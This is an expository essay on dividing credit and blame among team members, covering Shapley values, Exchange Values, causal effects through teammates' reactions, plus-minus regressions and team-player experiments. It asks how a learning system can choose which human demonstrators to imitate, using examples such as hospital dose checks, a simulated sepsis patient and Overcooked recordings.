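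The effect through reactions and the effect with the checker held fixed don't add up to the total when both are measured from the same starting point. Their sum is $0.02 - 0.45 = -0.43$, but the total is −0.05. The gap arises because the two choices partly do the same job. Its size, 0.38, is the same number that appeared earlier when labels and re-checks looked equally like compensation for each other. The theorem avoids the problem by measuring the second effect from the other end.

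### Who gets credit for the reaction

When several people react, we also have to divide the effect among them. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, which here means letting the agents react one after another, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. These shares always sum to the agents' joint effect. In a simulation with two agents, the sum of the effects of each agent reacting alone differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

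But the method gives no credit to people who help by telling others what to do. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model instructs two agents that deliver objects on a grid. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object when the language model had told it to take a pink one. The language model then sent the agent to the green delivery point. The language model's share of the effect was zero because it can't move anything itself. The method attributed all of the effect through reactions to the agent that followed the new instruction.

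This follows from the definition. If only the language model reacts, its instruction changes, but the agent still does what it originally did. If only the agent reacts, it behaves as if it had received the new instruction. By the same logic, a nurse who spotted a missing label and told the checker to look again would get no credit. Nor would the player in the air-defence experiments who noticed that a colleague was overloaded and sent two others to help. A learner that copied people according to these shares of credit would never learn to alert others to a problem.

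### A simulated patient

The paper's main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides it. In one case where treatment failed, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that if the clinician had overridden the AI and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding.

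About 0.374 of that effect (45.6%) comes through what the AI and the clinician would have done next, and about 0.446 (54.4%) comes through the patient's condition. A learner should therefore be careful about copying the override into a different team, because nearly half of the benefit depends on how this pair would have responded. It can't rely on getting the other 0.446 either, because that figure also assumes this pair's new responses.

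Estimates like these need more than success rates, because the same rates can fit different answers. Suppose an unlabelled dose got a full re-check and was correct, and we want to know how likely it is that the re-check saved it. Out of 100 unlabelled doses, 90 are correct after a re-check and 50 would be correct after a quick check. If re-checking never spoils a dose that a quick check would have got right, it saved 40 of the 90, or 44%. But if all ten of the doses that failed would have been correct after a quick check, perhaps because the checker misread something while going over them again, the re-check saved 50 of the 90, or 56%.

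Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such stories by assuming "noise monotonicity". Roughly, each uncertain event has a hidden amount of luck, and more luck never leads to an outcome lower in a fixed ranking, whatever the agents did. For the doses, this gives 44%. Any process of the kind they study can be modelled this way, and the assumption restricts only the answers to "what if" questions, so ordinary records can't refute it. In the sepsis simulation, five other randomly chosen rankings led to similar conclusions. This suggests that the choice of ranking matters little there, but it doesn't test the assumption itself.

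They also assume that separate events have independent luck. A busy night in a hospital breaks this assumption, because it makes the preparer more likely to forget a label and the checker more likely to miss an error. The paper acknowledges that real settings often violate such assumptions, and suggests calculating a range of possible effects when they do. For the re-checked dose, that range would be 44% to 56%, which may be precise enough for a learner.

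The averages in the hospital table don't depend on noise monotonicity, but most of them depend on combinations the pair never tried. Only the total effect of ±0.05 comes directly from the records, and covering distorts it most.

### Sharing out the blame

Much of this mathematics comes from research on accountability, which aims to divide blame for a bad result. In the sepsis case, for example, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should get 73.5% of the blame for accepting the ventilation, because the remaining 26.5% of the effect runs through the AI. If a rule like that divided blame well, a designer could copy whoever got the least blame.

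The 2021 paper on blame by Triantafyllou and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. It measures a team's shortfall as the difference between the best possible score and the actual one, and proves that no rule for dividing that shortfall can have all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole shortfall.
- **Symmetry:** people who contribute equally to the shortfall get equal shares.
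- **Invariance:** someone whose improvement would never help, whoever else improved, gets no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity:** a person who changes to behaviour that is at least as good for the team, while the others keep their policies, doesn't get more blame.

The proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 0, the team scores 0. It scores 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, and 0.9 for every other combination. When both choose 0, the shortfall is 2, and by symmetry each gets a blame of 1. If the first agent then switches to 1, the score rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. The second agent can no longer improve anything, with or without the first agent's help, so invariance gives it no blame. By efficiency, the first agent must take all the remaining blame, so its blame rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its switch improved the team's score.

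The Shapley value has the first three properties, so it lacks the fourth. A learner that used it to decide between the first agent's two choices would copy the one that scores 0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same fault in a simulation of compensating behaviour. One agent steers across a grid, and a second can take a small penalty to override its mistakes. The second agent does best when it has an accurate model of the first one's habits, but that isn't when it gets the least blame under the Shapley value. The rule can therefore penalise an agent for correctly anticipating its partner's errors.

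Covering also distorts comparisons between people. For two people, the Shapley value averages two quantities: how much the team would gain if one person began to act optimally alone, and how much it would gain if the other had already done so. Applied to the hospital example, it gives these shares:

| Preparer | Checker | Preparer's blame | Checker's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels half the doses | Re-checks unlabelled doses | 0.030 | 0.015 |
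| Labels half the doses | Always does a quick check | 0.130 | 0.115 |
| Labels 80% of doses | Always does a quick check | 0.052 | 0.058 |
| Labels every dose | Re-checks unlabelled doses | 0 | 0.020 |

The careless preparer, who labels half the doses, gets more than four times as much blame when the checker doesn't cover for him as when the checker does. When he is covered for, he gets less blame than a preparer who labels 80% of doses and works with a checker who doesn't cover. A machine that copied the less-blamed of those two would learn to skip half its labels. The ranking is right among preparers who share a checker, since the one who labels every dose gets no blame.

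In the last row, both people do exactly what the hospital wants, but the checker still gets blame, slightly more than she got with the careless preparer. The score ignores her time, so the best possible team would re-check everything, and she falls short of that more often when more doses are labelled.

### Blame when luck is involved

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value for settings where actions have uncertain results. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and they crash if neither stops. Braking has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop the first car and a 0.6 chance of failing to stop the second. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

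To divide responsibility, the method fixes what some of the cars did and has the rest do whatever makes a crash least likely. With both cars' choices fixed, the chance of a crash is 1. It is 0.6 if only the first car's choice is fixed, 0.2 if only the second's is, and 0.12 if neither is, because both could brake and still fail to stop. The first car's responsibility is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.2)=0.64$$

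and the second car's is 0.24. The first car gets more because its brakes work better, so it could have done more to prevent the crash. That seems fair, but both cars did the same thing. If a learner took the lower number as a sign of better driving, it would be copying a car that also failed to brake.

The rule gives the recorded hospital pair the same 0.030 and 0.015 as before. It also satisfies the first three properties in the 2021 proof, so the same kind of counterexample applies to it.

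A learner looking for behaviour to copy would prefer to divide credit for good results. For a desirable outcome, Mu and Najib suggest assuming that the other agents act to make it as likely as possible, and they conjecture that the rule's properties would still hold. But then nobody could get positive credit, because fixing one more person's behaviour can't raise the best chance the others can achieve. The hospital preparer would get −0.030 and the checker −0.015.

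In another example, they keep the original assumption for a good outcome, a safe crossing, so the other car does whatever makes that outcome least likely. Treating the hospital pair this way gives the preparer 0.125 and the checker 0.30, and a checker who never covers gets zero. These numbers look more like credit for helping, but they depend on imagining a colleague who tries to ruin the dose. That is even further from a real checker's reaction than a colleague whose action stays fixed.

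### What a rule for copying could leave out

A rule for deciding whom to copy doesn't have to divide up the whole shortfall, so it can give up efficiency and keep performance monotonicity. The 2021 paper's "marginal contribution" rule does this. It assigns each person blame equal to the amount the team would gain if that person alone did as well as possible and the others kept their policies. The shares may add up to more or less than the whole shortfall. That would be unfair in a disciplinary hearing, but it does no harm when a learner only has to choose which of two preparers to copy.

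The rule has other weaknesses. It gave nobody any blame when Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a team of four that could improve only if at least two members changed together. It also lets colleagues react as usual, so a person's score depends on who they work with. The careless preparer gets 0.025 when working with the checker who covers for them and 0.225 with the one who always does a quick check. Scores can therefore be compared safely only between people who had the same colleagues.

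A rule that assigns blame purely by results cannot account for a norm when following it would not have changed the result. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a crash between two drivers, both below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign, but no other action by that driver would have avoided the crash. The other broke no law but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A rule based on results gives the law-abiding driver more of the blame. A learner that copied the less-blamed driver would learn to run stop signs unless the designer specified that stopping is required.

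## Separating people by watching them in different teams

The careless preparer got far more blame when paired with one checker than with another, so to compare people fairly, we need to see them with the same colleagues. Work rotas often make this possible. If teams do better whenever a particular person joins them and worse when she leaves, she probably deserves some credit. An analyst can work this out from records of who was in each team, without knowing what anybody did. Franzmeyer and colleagues' Exchange Value also depends on seeing people in different groups.

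### Four people in five pairs

Suppose four people work in pairs, and a pair's score is the sum of two personal values that never change. The analyst has four scores:

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 |

These four equations have infinitely many solutions, although four equations with four unknowns normally have one. If person 1's value is $t$, the other three values must be $8-t$, $6-t$ and $t-2$, and any $t$ reproduces all four scores. The values might be 5, 3, 1 and 3, or 4, 4, 2 and 2.

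This happens because every pair has one person from the group {1, 4} and one from the group {2, 3}. Adding a point to both people in one group and taking a point from both in the other leaves every total unchanged. Observing a pair from within one group solves the problem. If persons 1 and 4 score 8 together, then $t + (t-2) = 8$, so $t = 5$ and the values are 5, 3, 1 and 3.

Hospital teams of one preparer and one checker always have this two-group structure. Their scores can't show how much credit preparers deserve compared with checkers, no matter how often the staff change partners. But a designer who only needs to choose a preparer to copy can still use the scores to find the better one, since persons 1 and 4 differ by 2 whatever $t$ is.

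*Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) extends this reasoning to teams of any size and gives a test for whose values the data can determine. If one player replaces another in a team of five, the change in the score gives the difference between their values, but not the value of either. No amount of data can separate the values of two people who always work together, just as it can't separate choices that always occur together.

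Sports analysts often face a milder version of this problem. The ice hockey player Daniel Sedin spent 92% of his playing time alongside his twin, Henrik. *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players* (2010) estimated Daniel's contribution at 0.71 and Henrik's at 0.42, with an error of about 0.33 on each, so the estimates don't show which twin was better.

*Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) gives an example of how little evidence such estimates can rest on. In an imaginary ten-minute basketball game, player A is on court for seven minutes, always with player B. B plays one minute without A, and the team loses that minute by two points. A regression gives A a value of 2 and B a value of 0. Only that one minute separates them, and if the team had lost it by one point instead of two, A and B would each have got 1.

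Basketball analysts usually stabilize such estimates with ridge regression, according to *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026). But when the data barely distinguish two people, the penalty on large values determines much of how the credit is divided between them, as it did with the label and the quick check.

### When one member covers for another

Now suppose person 4 covers for person 3 when they work together, so that their pair scores 6 instead of 4. No set of four personal values fits all five scores any more. The usual solution is least squares, which picks the values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

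| Person | Value without covering | Value with covering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (receives help) | 1 | 2 | +1.0 |
| 4 (gives help) | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

The person who was helped gains twice as much credit as the helper. Person 1, who was not involved, loses half a point.

The calculation ignores who helped whom, so the numbers would be the same if person 3 had covered for person 4. Person 4 gains less because two other pairs, with persons 1 and 2, limit how far person 4's value can rise. Person 3 has only one other pair, with person 1. As person 3's value rises, person 1's has to fall for the pair to stay close to the 6 they scored together.

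We can't tell from the errors which people helped each other, either. The fitted values miss four of the five scores by exactly 0.5. Persons 3 and 4 might do 2 points better together than their true values suggest, but the same scores would arise if persons 1 and 2 did 2 points better, or if persons 1 and 3, or 2 and 4, did 2 points worse. Person 3's true value could be 1, 2 or 3, depending on which explanation is right.

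To fix this, Josephs and Upton consider adding a term for each pair of players. In the five-pair example, a single extra term for persons 3 and 4 would restore the original values and give the pair a bonus of 2. But the analyst would have to know which pair needed the term, and the bonus would belong to the pair, so it wouldn't show who covered for whom. Josephs and Upton find this impractical for larger combinations because the number of terms grows too quickly. A squad of 15 players contains 105 pairs and 3,003 possible teams of five. One method they propose instead keeps a single value for each player but adds the combined results of every pair, trio and so on to the data. This method also uses only scores and line-ups, so it can't show who covered for whom either.

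The results of real teams do differ from the sum of their members' individual values. Bonhomme studied economists who write papers together and inventors who share patents, and found in both groups that highly able people achieved more together than that sum would suggest. When one member catches another's mistakes, two able people usually achieve less than the sum, because a good checker adds most beside a weak preparer.

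### Random teams in a laboratory

Random assignment prevents managers and friends from influencing who works with whom. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, first tested people alone on three tasks: finding the peak of a hidden mathematical function by guessing, memorising words, pictures and stories, and completing visual patterns. The participants then visited a laboratory twice, each time working in two randomly chosen teams of three. Every team had one person each of higher, medium and lower solo skill. The final analysis covered 255 people in 343 teams.

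Weidmann and Deming used the members' solo scores to predict each team's score. A person's "team player index" is the average amount by which their teams beat the prediction:

$$\hat\beta_i = \text{average over } i\text{'s teams of (actual score} - \text{predicted score)}$$

Adding a grandmaster to a chess team would improve it, but the grandmaster would count as a team player only if the team did better than expected from the grandmaster's skill.

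People one standard deviation above average as team players raised their teams' scores by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. When Weidmann and Deming simulated 5,000 random allocations of people to teams, fewer than 3% produced an effect that large. Without adjusting for skill, the effect was 0.24. When they adjusted every task for all three solo skills, the effect was 0.11 and significant only at the 10% level.

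The experiment provides better evidence that team players exist than that any particular person is one. Weidmann and Deming acknowledge that four teams give only a noisy estimate for any one person. Even if luck played no part, four teams would usually include eight different teammates, whose contributions wouldn't fully average out. If contributions add up, the teammates would add half as much variance to the index as the real differences between people do.

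The index also can't distinguish helpers from the people they help. All three members of a team get the same difference between actual and predicted score, so if one covers for another, every member's index rises equally, including that of the member who did nothing.

As a further test, 85 teams tried a code-breaking task that wasn't used to calculate the index. Teams with a higher average index did better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.185). Teams with at least one strong team player did significantly better (p = 0.041), but that comparison was not planned in advance.

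It's also unclear whether the same people help on every kind of task. In an appendix, Weidmann and Deming estimate the effect separately for each task, at 0.19 for patterns, 0.24 for the hidden function and 0.28 for memory. The combined effect should be about 0.24 if the same people were the best team players on all three tasks, and about 0.14 if being a team player on one task were unrelated to being one on another. The actual combined effect is 0.13, which is much closer to 0.14, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question.

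### Do team players make others try harder?

Team players scored somewhat higher on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.16), but their IQ was no higher than other people's after Weidmann and Deming adjusted for skill at the tasks. One possible explanation is that socially perceptive people motivate their teammates.

Teams that rushed the pattern task, handing in their answers with more than 15 seconds to spare, got 54% of the items right, while the others got 63%. Only 5% of teams with a strong team player rushed, compared with 13% of the rest. This is weak evidence because the index comes partly from those same scores, so anyone who happened to be in a team that didn't rush would tend to get a higher one.

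The memory task provides a better test. In 92% of teams, each member memorised a different type of material, so teammates couldn't directly help each other remember it. People still scored 0.09 standard deviations higher when their teammates' average on the emotion test was one standard deviation higher. Random assignment makes it likely that the teammates caused the higher scores, but it doesn't show what they did. They may have encouraged people, made them feel calmer or helped to agree a plan beforehand. Weidmann and Deming call the evidence about effort suggestive and say their experiment wasn't designed to separate the possible explanations.

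If encouragement is the explanation, it would be hard for a machine to learn from ordinary records. The extra effort shows up in the work of the person who was encouraged, so the machine might give that person all the credit.

### Age of Empires 2

Elbert, Kosse and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Team Success?*, looked for team players in a much larger data set of 1,623,828 team matches of the online strategy game Age of Empires 2, played between 2019 and 2023. In each match, two teams of two to four players gather resources, build armies and fight. A matchmaking program forms teams with similar ratings from the available players. Friends can enter together, and the program then fills any remaining places, so Elbert and colleagues describe the assignment as "quasi-random".

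They used half the team matches to predict the winner from the players' ratings in solo matches, their speed and their experience. Each player's score was the average difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. They then tested whether these scores predicted the results of the other half of the matches, which avoids the circularity in the laboratory finding about rushing.

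The scores predicted new results. When a team's average score was one standard deviation further above its opponents', its odds of winning were about 54% higher, which would raise its chance of winning an even match from 50% to 60%. The same advantage in individual skill and experience would raise the chance to about 70%.

How often teammates had played together made almost no difference by itself. A team with one standard deviation more shared experience than its opponents would have a 50.4% chance of winning instead of 50%. But the team player scores predicted results better among teammates who knew each other well, and in larger teams. Elbert and colleagues conclude that shared experience makes socially skilled players more effective.

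The result about familiarity has another possible explanation. If two friends regularly play together, each one's score includes the other's contribution and any effect specific to their partnership. Those scores would predict best when the same two friends play together again, even if neither helps strangers at all. This could be happening even though most teams in the data appear only once, because two friends who play with a new third person each time form a new team every time.

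Elbert and colleagues checked whether the differences between actual and predicted results were distributed the same way in matches between strangers as in the full data, and found no significant difference. However, the two distributions could match even if different players did well in each set of matches. A stronger test would be to calculate every player's score using only matches with strangers and check whether it predicted results with other strangers.

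The researchers also never measured social skills. A player who had neglected solo matches might have an outdated solo rating, and would look like a team player only because they were better than that rating suggested. Players may also be good at parts of the game that matter only in teams, such as supplying an ally with troops.

Elbert and colleagues found that the scores worked best when they used only players with at least 25 matches, and they suggest 25 as a benchmark for other settings. That would be far too low for the hospital, because the standard error of a pair's success rate after 25 doses would be about 0.05, as large as the difference between labelled and unlabelled doses in the original records.

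### Which act helped, and which partner

All these methods give credit to people, not to their actions. A checker's high score might come from her re-checks, from reminding the preparer to add labels, or from a calm manner that prevents mistakes. A machine that copied everything she did would pick up her irrelevant habits along with the useful ones. If it could copy only some of what she did, the designer couldn't tell from her score which parts to keep.

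A single score per person also leaves out which partners the person helps. Suppose a hospital randomly pairs two preparers with two checkers. The careful preparer always labels, and the careless one never does. The reliable checker re-checks every unlabelled dose, and the hurried one always does a quick check:

| Checker | With the careful preparer | With the careless preparer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
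| Reliable | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| Hurried | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 |

The reliable checker is better by 0.20 on average, but she is better by 0.40 with the careless preparer and no better with the careful one. If only one preparer in ten were careless, her average advantage would drop to 0.04, even though her behaviour would be the same. Her score therefore depends partly on how often other people are careless. It would also be a poor guide to how useful a copy of her would be on a ward where everyone labels.

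Some evidence suggests that people who get good results with one kind of partner also get them with another. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) randomly assigned each of 249 leaders to six teams of human followers, and also had them lead teams of AI agents. The leaders had to gather clues from their followers to solve puzzles. The correlation between a leader's results with people and with AI agents was 0.81 after correcting for measurement noise, or 0.69 after adjusting for individual skills such as puzzle-solving.

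But the two tests used the same kind of puzzle, and the AI followers didn't reproduce the variety of human behaviour. The experiment also didn't test whether a leader who did well with careful followers would do equally well with careless ones. A learner would need to know this to distinguish compensating choices from norm-carrying ones.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found that working well with a partner is partly separate from working well alone. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI model. At least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with the AI could not be predicted from their ability to work alone. Each person worked with only one of two models, so the data can't show whether someone who did well with one would also do well with the other.

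### When managers or friends choose the teams

A regression can work even if teams aren't formed at random. In Bonhomme's framework, managers may consider people's abilities when forming teams, as long as their choices don't also depend on other things that affect the score. This condition fails when managers know something about the job ahead that isn't in the records.

Suppose a busy night lowers any pair's score by 2 points, and a manager always gives persons 1 and 4 the busy nights when they work together. In the original five-pair example, that pair's score falls from 8 to 6, and the estimated values change from 5, 3, 1 and 3 to 4, 4, 2 and 2. Persons 1 and 4 each lose a point because they took the hard work, while persons 2 and 3, who worked no busy nights, each gain one. The new values fit all five scores perfectly, so the analyst can't tell from the fit that anything is wrong.

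Friendship can cause the opposite error. If people 1 and 4 choose to work together because they get on well, and getting on well adds 2 points to their score, the estimated values become 6, 2, 0 and 4. The friends gain a point each at the expense of the other two, and the fit is again perfect.

Simple averages are even more vulnerable, because they don't adjust for who a person's partners were. A sensible hospital manager might always pair the reliable checker with the careless preparer and the hurried checker with the careful one. The reliable checker's doses would then be correct 90% of the time and the hurried checker's 95%, so the better checker would look worse. A regression couldn't correct this either, because nobody would change partners.

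Some firms do spread their talent this way. In *No Line Left Behind*, Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues (2023) found that a large Indian manufacturer tended to put its better workers under its worse managers, although pairing the best workers with the best managers would have raised productivity by up to 4%. In a 2020 version of the paper, Adhvaryu and colleagues explain that the firm needed every production line to reach a minimum standard to keep its important customers.

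In *Stable Matching on the Job?*, Cowgill, Davis and colleagues studied how a large organisation matched its staff to jobs. The firm tended to prefer matching stronger people with weaker ones, while people's own preferences tended to match strong with strong. If teams form in the same ways, average team scores will make the best people look worse than they are when managers choose the teams, and better than they are when the members choose.

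Volunteering for a role can also mislead a learner. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned managers to several teams at random. People who wanted to be in charge did worse as managers than people given the role at random. Records of teams with volunteer leaders might therefore contain few of the leaders most worth copying.

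A hospital that wanted to learn from its rotas would need staff to change partners sometimes for reasons unrelated to how hard the work was likely to be. A few weeks of random pairing would achieve this, if the hospital could do it safely. Changes caused by staff sickness may be less useful, because staff may be ill most often on the same winter nights that bring the most patients.

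## Exchange Values and choosing whom to imitate

Once people have worked with enough different partners, a designer can use records of who worked together to choose whom a machine should imitate. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate each person's Exchange Value, which is how much a group's score changes when that person replaces another member. They then train the machine to imitate only the people with the highest values. The idea first appeared in *Who to imitate*, a 2023 precursor to their paper.

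### Credit by order of arrival

The Exchange Value is a variation on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the members of a group arrive one at a time. Each arrival changes the group's score, and the newcomer gets credit for the change. Since the change depends on who is already there, we average over every possible order of arrival. If $v(C)$ is the score of a group $C$, an empty group scores 0, and there are $n$ members, then member $i$'s Shapley value is

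$$SV_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(\text{those before } i, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\,\big]$$

The members' values always add up to the score of the full group.

For the hospital dose, let the two players be the careful options: the preparer's label and the checker's full re-check. Until a player "arrives", that person does the minimum, which means no label or only a quick check. The chance of a correct dose is 0.50 when both do the minimum, so we subtract 0.50 from every score:

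| Who takes care | Chance of a correct dose | Score $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0 |
| Preparer only | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Checker only | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The label adds 0.45 if it comes first and 0.07 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.26. The re-check adds 0.40 or 0.02 in the same two cases, so its Shapley value is 0.21.

Both values are far below what each act achieves alone, because the acts' effects largely overlap. Separately they would add 0.45 and 0.40, or 0.85 in total, but together they add only 0.47. The Shapley value subtracts half of the 0.38 difference from each. If two acts are perfect substitutes, each gets half the credit, so Suzy and Billy would each get 1/2 for the broken bottle, although only Suzy's rock hit it.

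This improves on difference rewards, which gave two careful people 0.07 and 0.02 and left most of their joint achievement unassigned. But it treats the label and the re-check equally, so it can't show that the hospital wants the label as a routine and the re-check as a backup.

Some researchers avoid averaging over all the orders because their number grows so fast with team size. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), on teams of software agents, approximates a worker agent's Shapley value by masking that agent's part of a finished record and measuring the drop in the score. This measures only the credit the agent would get for arriving last, so in the hospital example it would again give 0.07 and 0.02.

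Calculating Shapley values also requires comparing groups of different sizes. A football team has eleven players, and as Franzmeyer and colleagues point out, nobody ever sees how it would do with twelve. The hospital calculation avoids this problem by treating an absent person as one who does the minimum, which the designer has to define. Other researchers have replaced absent agents with ones that act at random, which requires a simulator.

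### Swapping people instead of removing them

The Exchange Value compares groups of the same size. Put everyone except person $i$ in a random order and take the first $m$ people. Then let $i$ replace the last of them:

$$\Gamma_i = v(\text{first } m-1 \text{ people, plus } i) - v(\text{first } m \text{ people})$$

Person $i$'s Exchange Value is the average of $\Gamma_i$ over all orders and all group sizes from 1 to $n-1$. If the records contain only teams of five, we average over that size alone. The result is the average score of all possible teams of five that include $i$ minus the average score of those that don't.

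When every group size is possible, Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that

$$EV_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(SV_i - \frac{v(N)}{n}\right)$$

where $v(N)$ is the score of all $n$ people together. In other words, we take a person's Shapley value, subtract an equal share of the total and rescale, so both measures rank people in the same order. For the hospital, an equal share is $0.47/2 = 0.235$. The preparer's Exchange Value is $2(0.26 - 0.235) = +0.05$ and the checker's is $2(0.21 - 0.235) = -0.05$. With two players this is simply the difference between what each achieves alone, 0.45 and 0.40.

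Exchange Values always add up to zero, so an average contributor has a value of zero. Someone who adds nothing to any group gets $-v(N)/(n-1)$. The checker's value is negative even though a full re-check improves the odds with or without a label. A learner that kept only data from people with positive values would discard her re-checks.

However, scoring single acts this way extends the method beyond its original use. Franzmeyer and colleagues score people, and they assume a symmetric game, in which players can swap positions without changing anything else. Preparers and checkers do different jobs, so a hospital would have to swap preparers only with preparers and checkers only with checkers.

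The careful and careless preparers and the reliable and hurried checkers form four possible pairs. If each pair handles the same number of doses, the careful preparer averages 0.95 and the careless one 0.70, so their Exchange Values are +0.25 and −0.25. The reliable checker gets +0.20 and the hurried one −0.20. In this case, the method correctly picks the careful preparer and the reliable checker.

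An Exchange Value still can't show who helped whom. If the four people in the five-pair example worked in all six possible pairs, and person 4 covered for person 3, both of their Exchange Values would rise by two-thirds of a point, and the other two people's would each fall by the same amount.

### Cloning only the best people

With the values in hand, Franzmeyer and colleagues train a policy $\pi_\theta$ by minimising

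$$-\sum_{n}\ \sum_{(s,\,a^n)} \log \pi_\theta(a^n \mid s)\cdot \mathbb{1}(EV_n > c)$$

where $a^n$ is what person $n$ did in situation $s$. The last factor is 1 if the person's Exchange Value is above a threshold $c$ and 0 otherwise. Everything else is ordinary behaviour cloning. A higher threshold gives the learner better demonstrators but less data.

With a threshold of zero, the hospital's learner would copy only the careful preparer and label every dose. Keeping only the correct doses from the same four pairs would raise the share of labelled doses from 50% to just 58%.

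Choosing which individuals to imitate also keeps the examples of good workers alongside weak colleagues, which a machine needs if it will work with fallible people. For example, the learner can imitate the reliable checker who re-checks the careless preparer's doses without imitating the preparer, who left off the labels.

But the choice takes longer when the checker covers well for the preparers. With the hurried checker, the two preparers' success rates differ by 0.45, and the designer would need about six doses from each preparer for that gap to be twice its standard error. With the reliable checker, the gap is 0.05, and the designer would need about 220 doses from each.

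### Sparse and anonymous records

A pool of 100 people can form more than 75 million teams of five, and real records cover a tiny fraction of them. If someone appears in only two or three teams, their Exchange Value depends mostly on luck and on their teammates.

To reduce the noise, Franzmeyer and colleagues sort people into clusters and calculate one Exchange Value per cluster from its members' pooled records. They choose the clusters that maximize the variance of Exchange Values across people. High variance is a sign of a good grouping, because random clusters mix strong and weak people and all end up with values near the average.

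Clustering people to get the widest spread in Exchange Values provably sorts them by their hidden individual contributions, provided that a group's score is the sum of those contributions. That condition fails when members cover for each other. In small samples, luck also widens the spread, so the clustering may partly sort people by how lucky they were.

Anonymous records are harder still. If everyone gets a new identifier each time, all the members of a group must get equal credit.

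Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore add information about behaviour. In two of their games, they describe each participant by how often that participant took each action in the most common situations. In the third, they use TF-IDF, a text-search technique that gives more weight to features that are frequent in one record but rare in the others. They generate many clusterings from these descriptions and pick the one with the largest variance in Exchange Values. Where they could compare the estimates with the true values, this method greatly reduced the error for anonymous data.

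Credit now goes to a style of behaviour, which can bring back confounding. Suppose the original hospital records give the checker a new identifier for every dose. The checkers then fall into two groups, those who fully re-checked the dose and those who checked it quickly. Doses were correct 90% of the time in the first group and 95% in the second. The re-checkers get an Exchange Value of −0.05, and the learner discards them.

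This mistake is avoidable if an identifier lasts a whole shift. Each record then shows the same checker handling both labelled and unlabelled doses, and a description that includes the label would reveal one consistent style. So whether anonymous records are safe to use depends on how much of each person's behaviour they show.

### Results from three games

The only test on human data uses anonymous recordings of Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soups in a small kitchen. Carroll and colleagues published the recordings in 2019. Franzmeyer and colleagues also generated games with 100 software players whose skill ranged from adversarial to nearly optimal. In one set, skill varied evenly across that range. In another, a quarter of the players were adversarial and the rest nearly optimal.

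They compared their method with plain cloning and with outcome filtering, which clones everyone in the highest-scoring games. Both selective methods used the top half, of people or of games:

| Kitchen | Demonstrators | Plain cloning | Outcome filtering | Exchange Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | People | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
| Coordination Ring | People | 104.9 | 102.2 | 114.9 |
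| Cramped Room | Software, evenly mixed skill | 10.8 | 54.2 | 91.6 |
| Coordination Ring | Software, evenly mixed skill | 15.4 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| Cramped Room | Software, a quarter adversarial | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Coordination Ring | Software, a quarter adversarial | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

A delivered soup normally earns 20 points, according to *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026). At that rate, imitating people chosen by Exchange Value earned the equivalent of about 0.9 more soups per game than plain cloning in Cramped Room, and half a soup more in Coordination Ring.

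The human results, each averaged over five training runs, are positive but modest. In a t-test on the published means and standard deviations, the differences from plain cloning in Cramped Room and from outcome filtering in Coordination Ring are significant (p < .05), but the other two human comparisons are not.

The five runs also reuse the same recordings, so they don't show whether other players would give the same result. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which uses the same human data set, reports 19 games in Cramped Room and 18 in Coordination Ring. The top half of the players would then include fewer than 20 people in each kitchen.

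In the last row of the table, outcome filtering did slightly better, an exception that Franzmeyer and colleagues don't discuss alongside their results. The difference of 2.2 points is within the noise, and no method averaged even one soup a game, so I read this row more as all the methods failing than as outcome filtering succeeding.

The row above it is more puzzling. Choosing players scored 104.2 and choosing games scored 64.8, though both kept the same amount of data. If pairs formed at random, about 56% of them contained no adversary, so keeping the best half of the games could have removed every adversary, as could keeping the best half of the players.

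Perhaps chance affected the scores so much that some adversaries got through the outcome filter. Some of the method's advantage may instead come from showing the copies how good players compensate for bad partners. Good players had an adversarial partner in about a quarter of their games, and outcome filtering would mostly discard those games. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test this second explanation.

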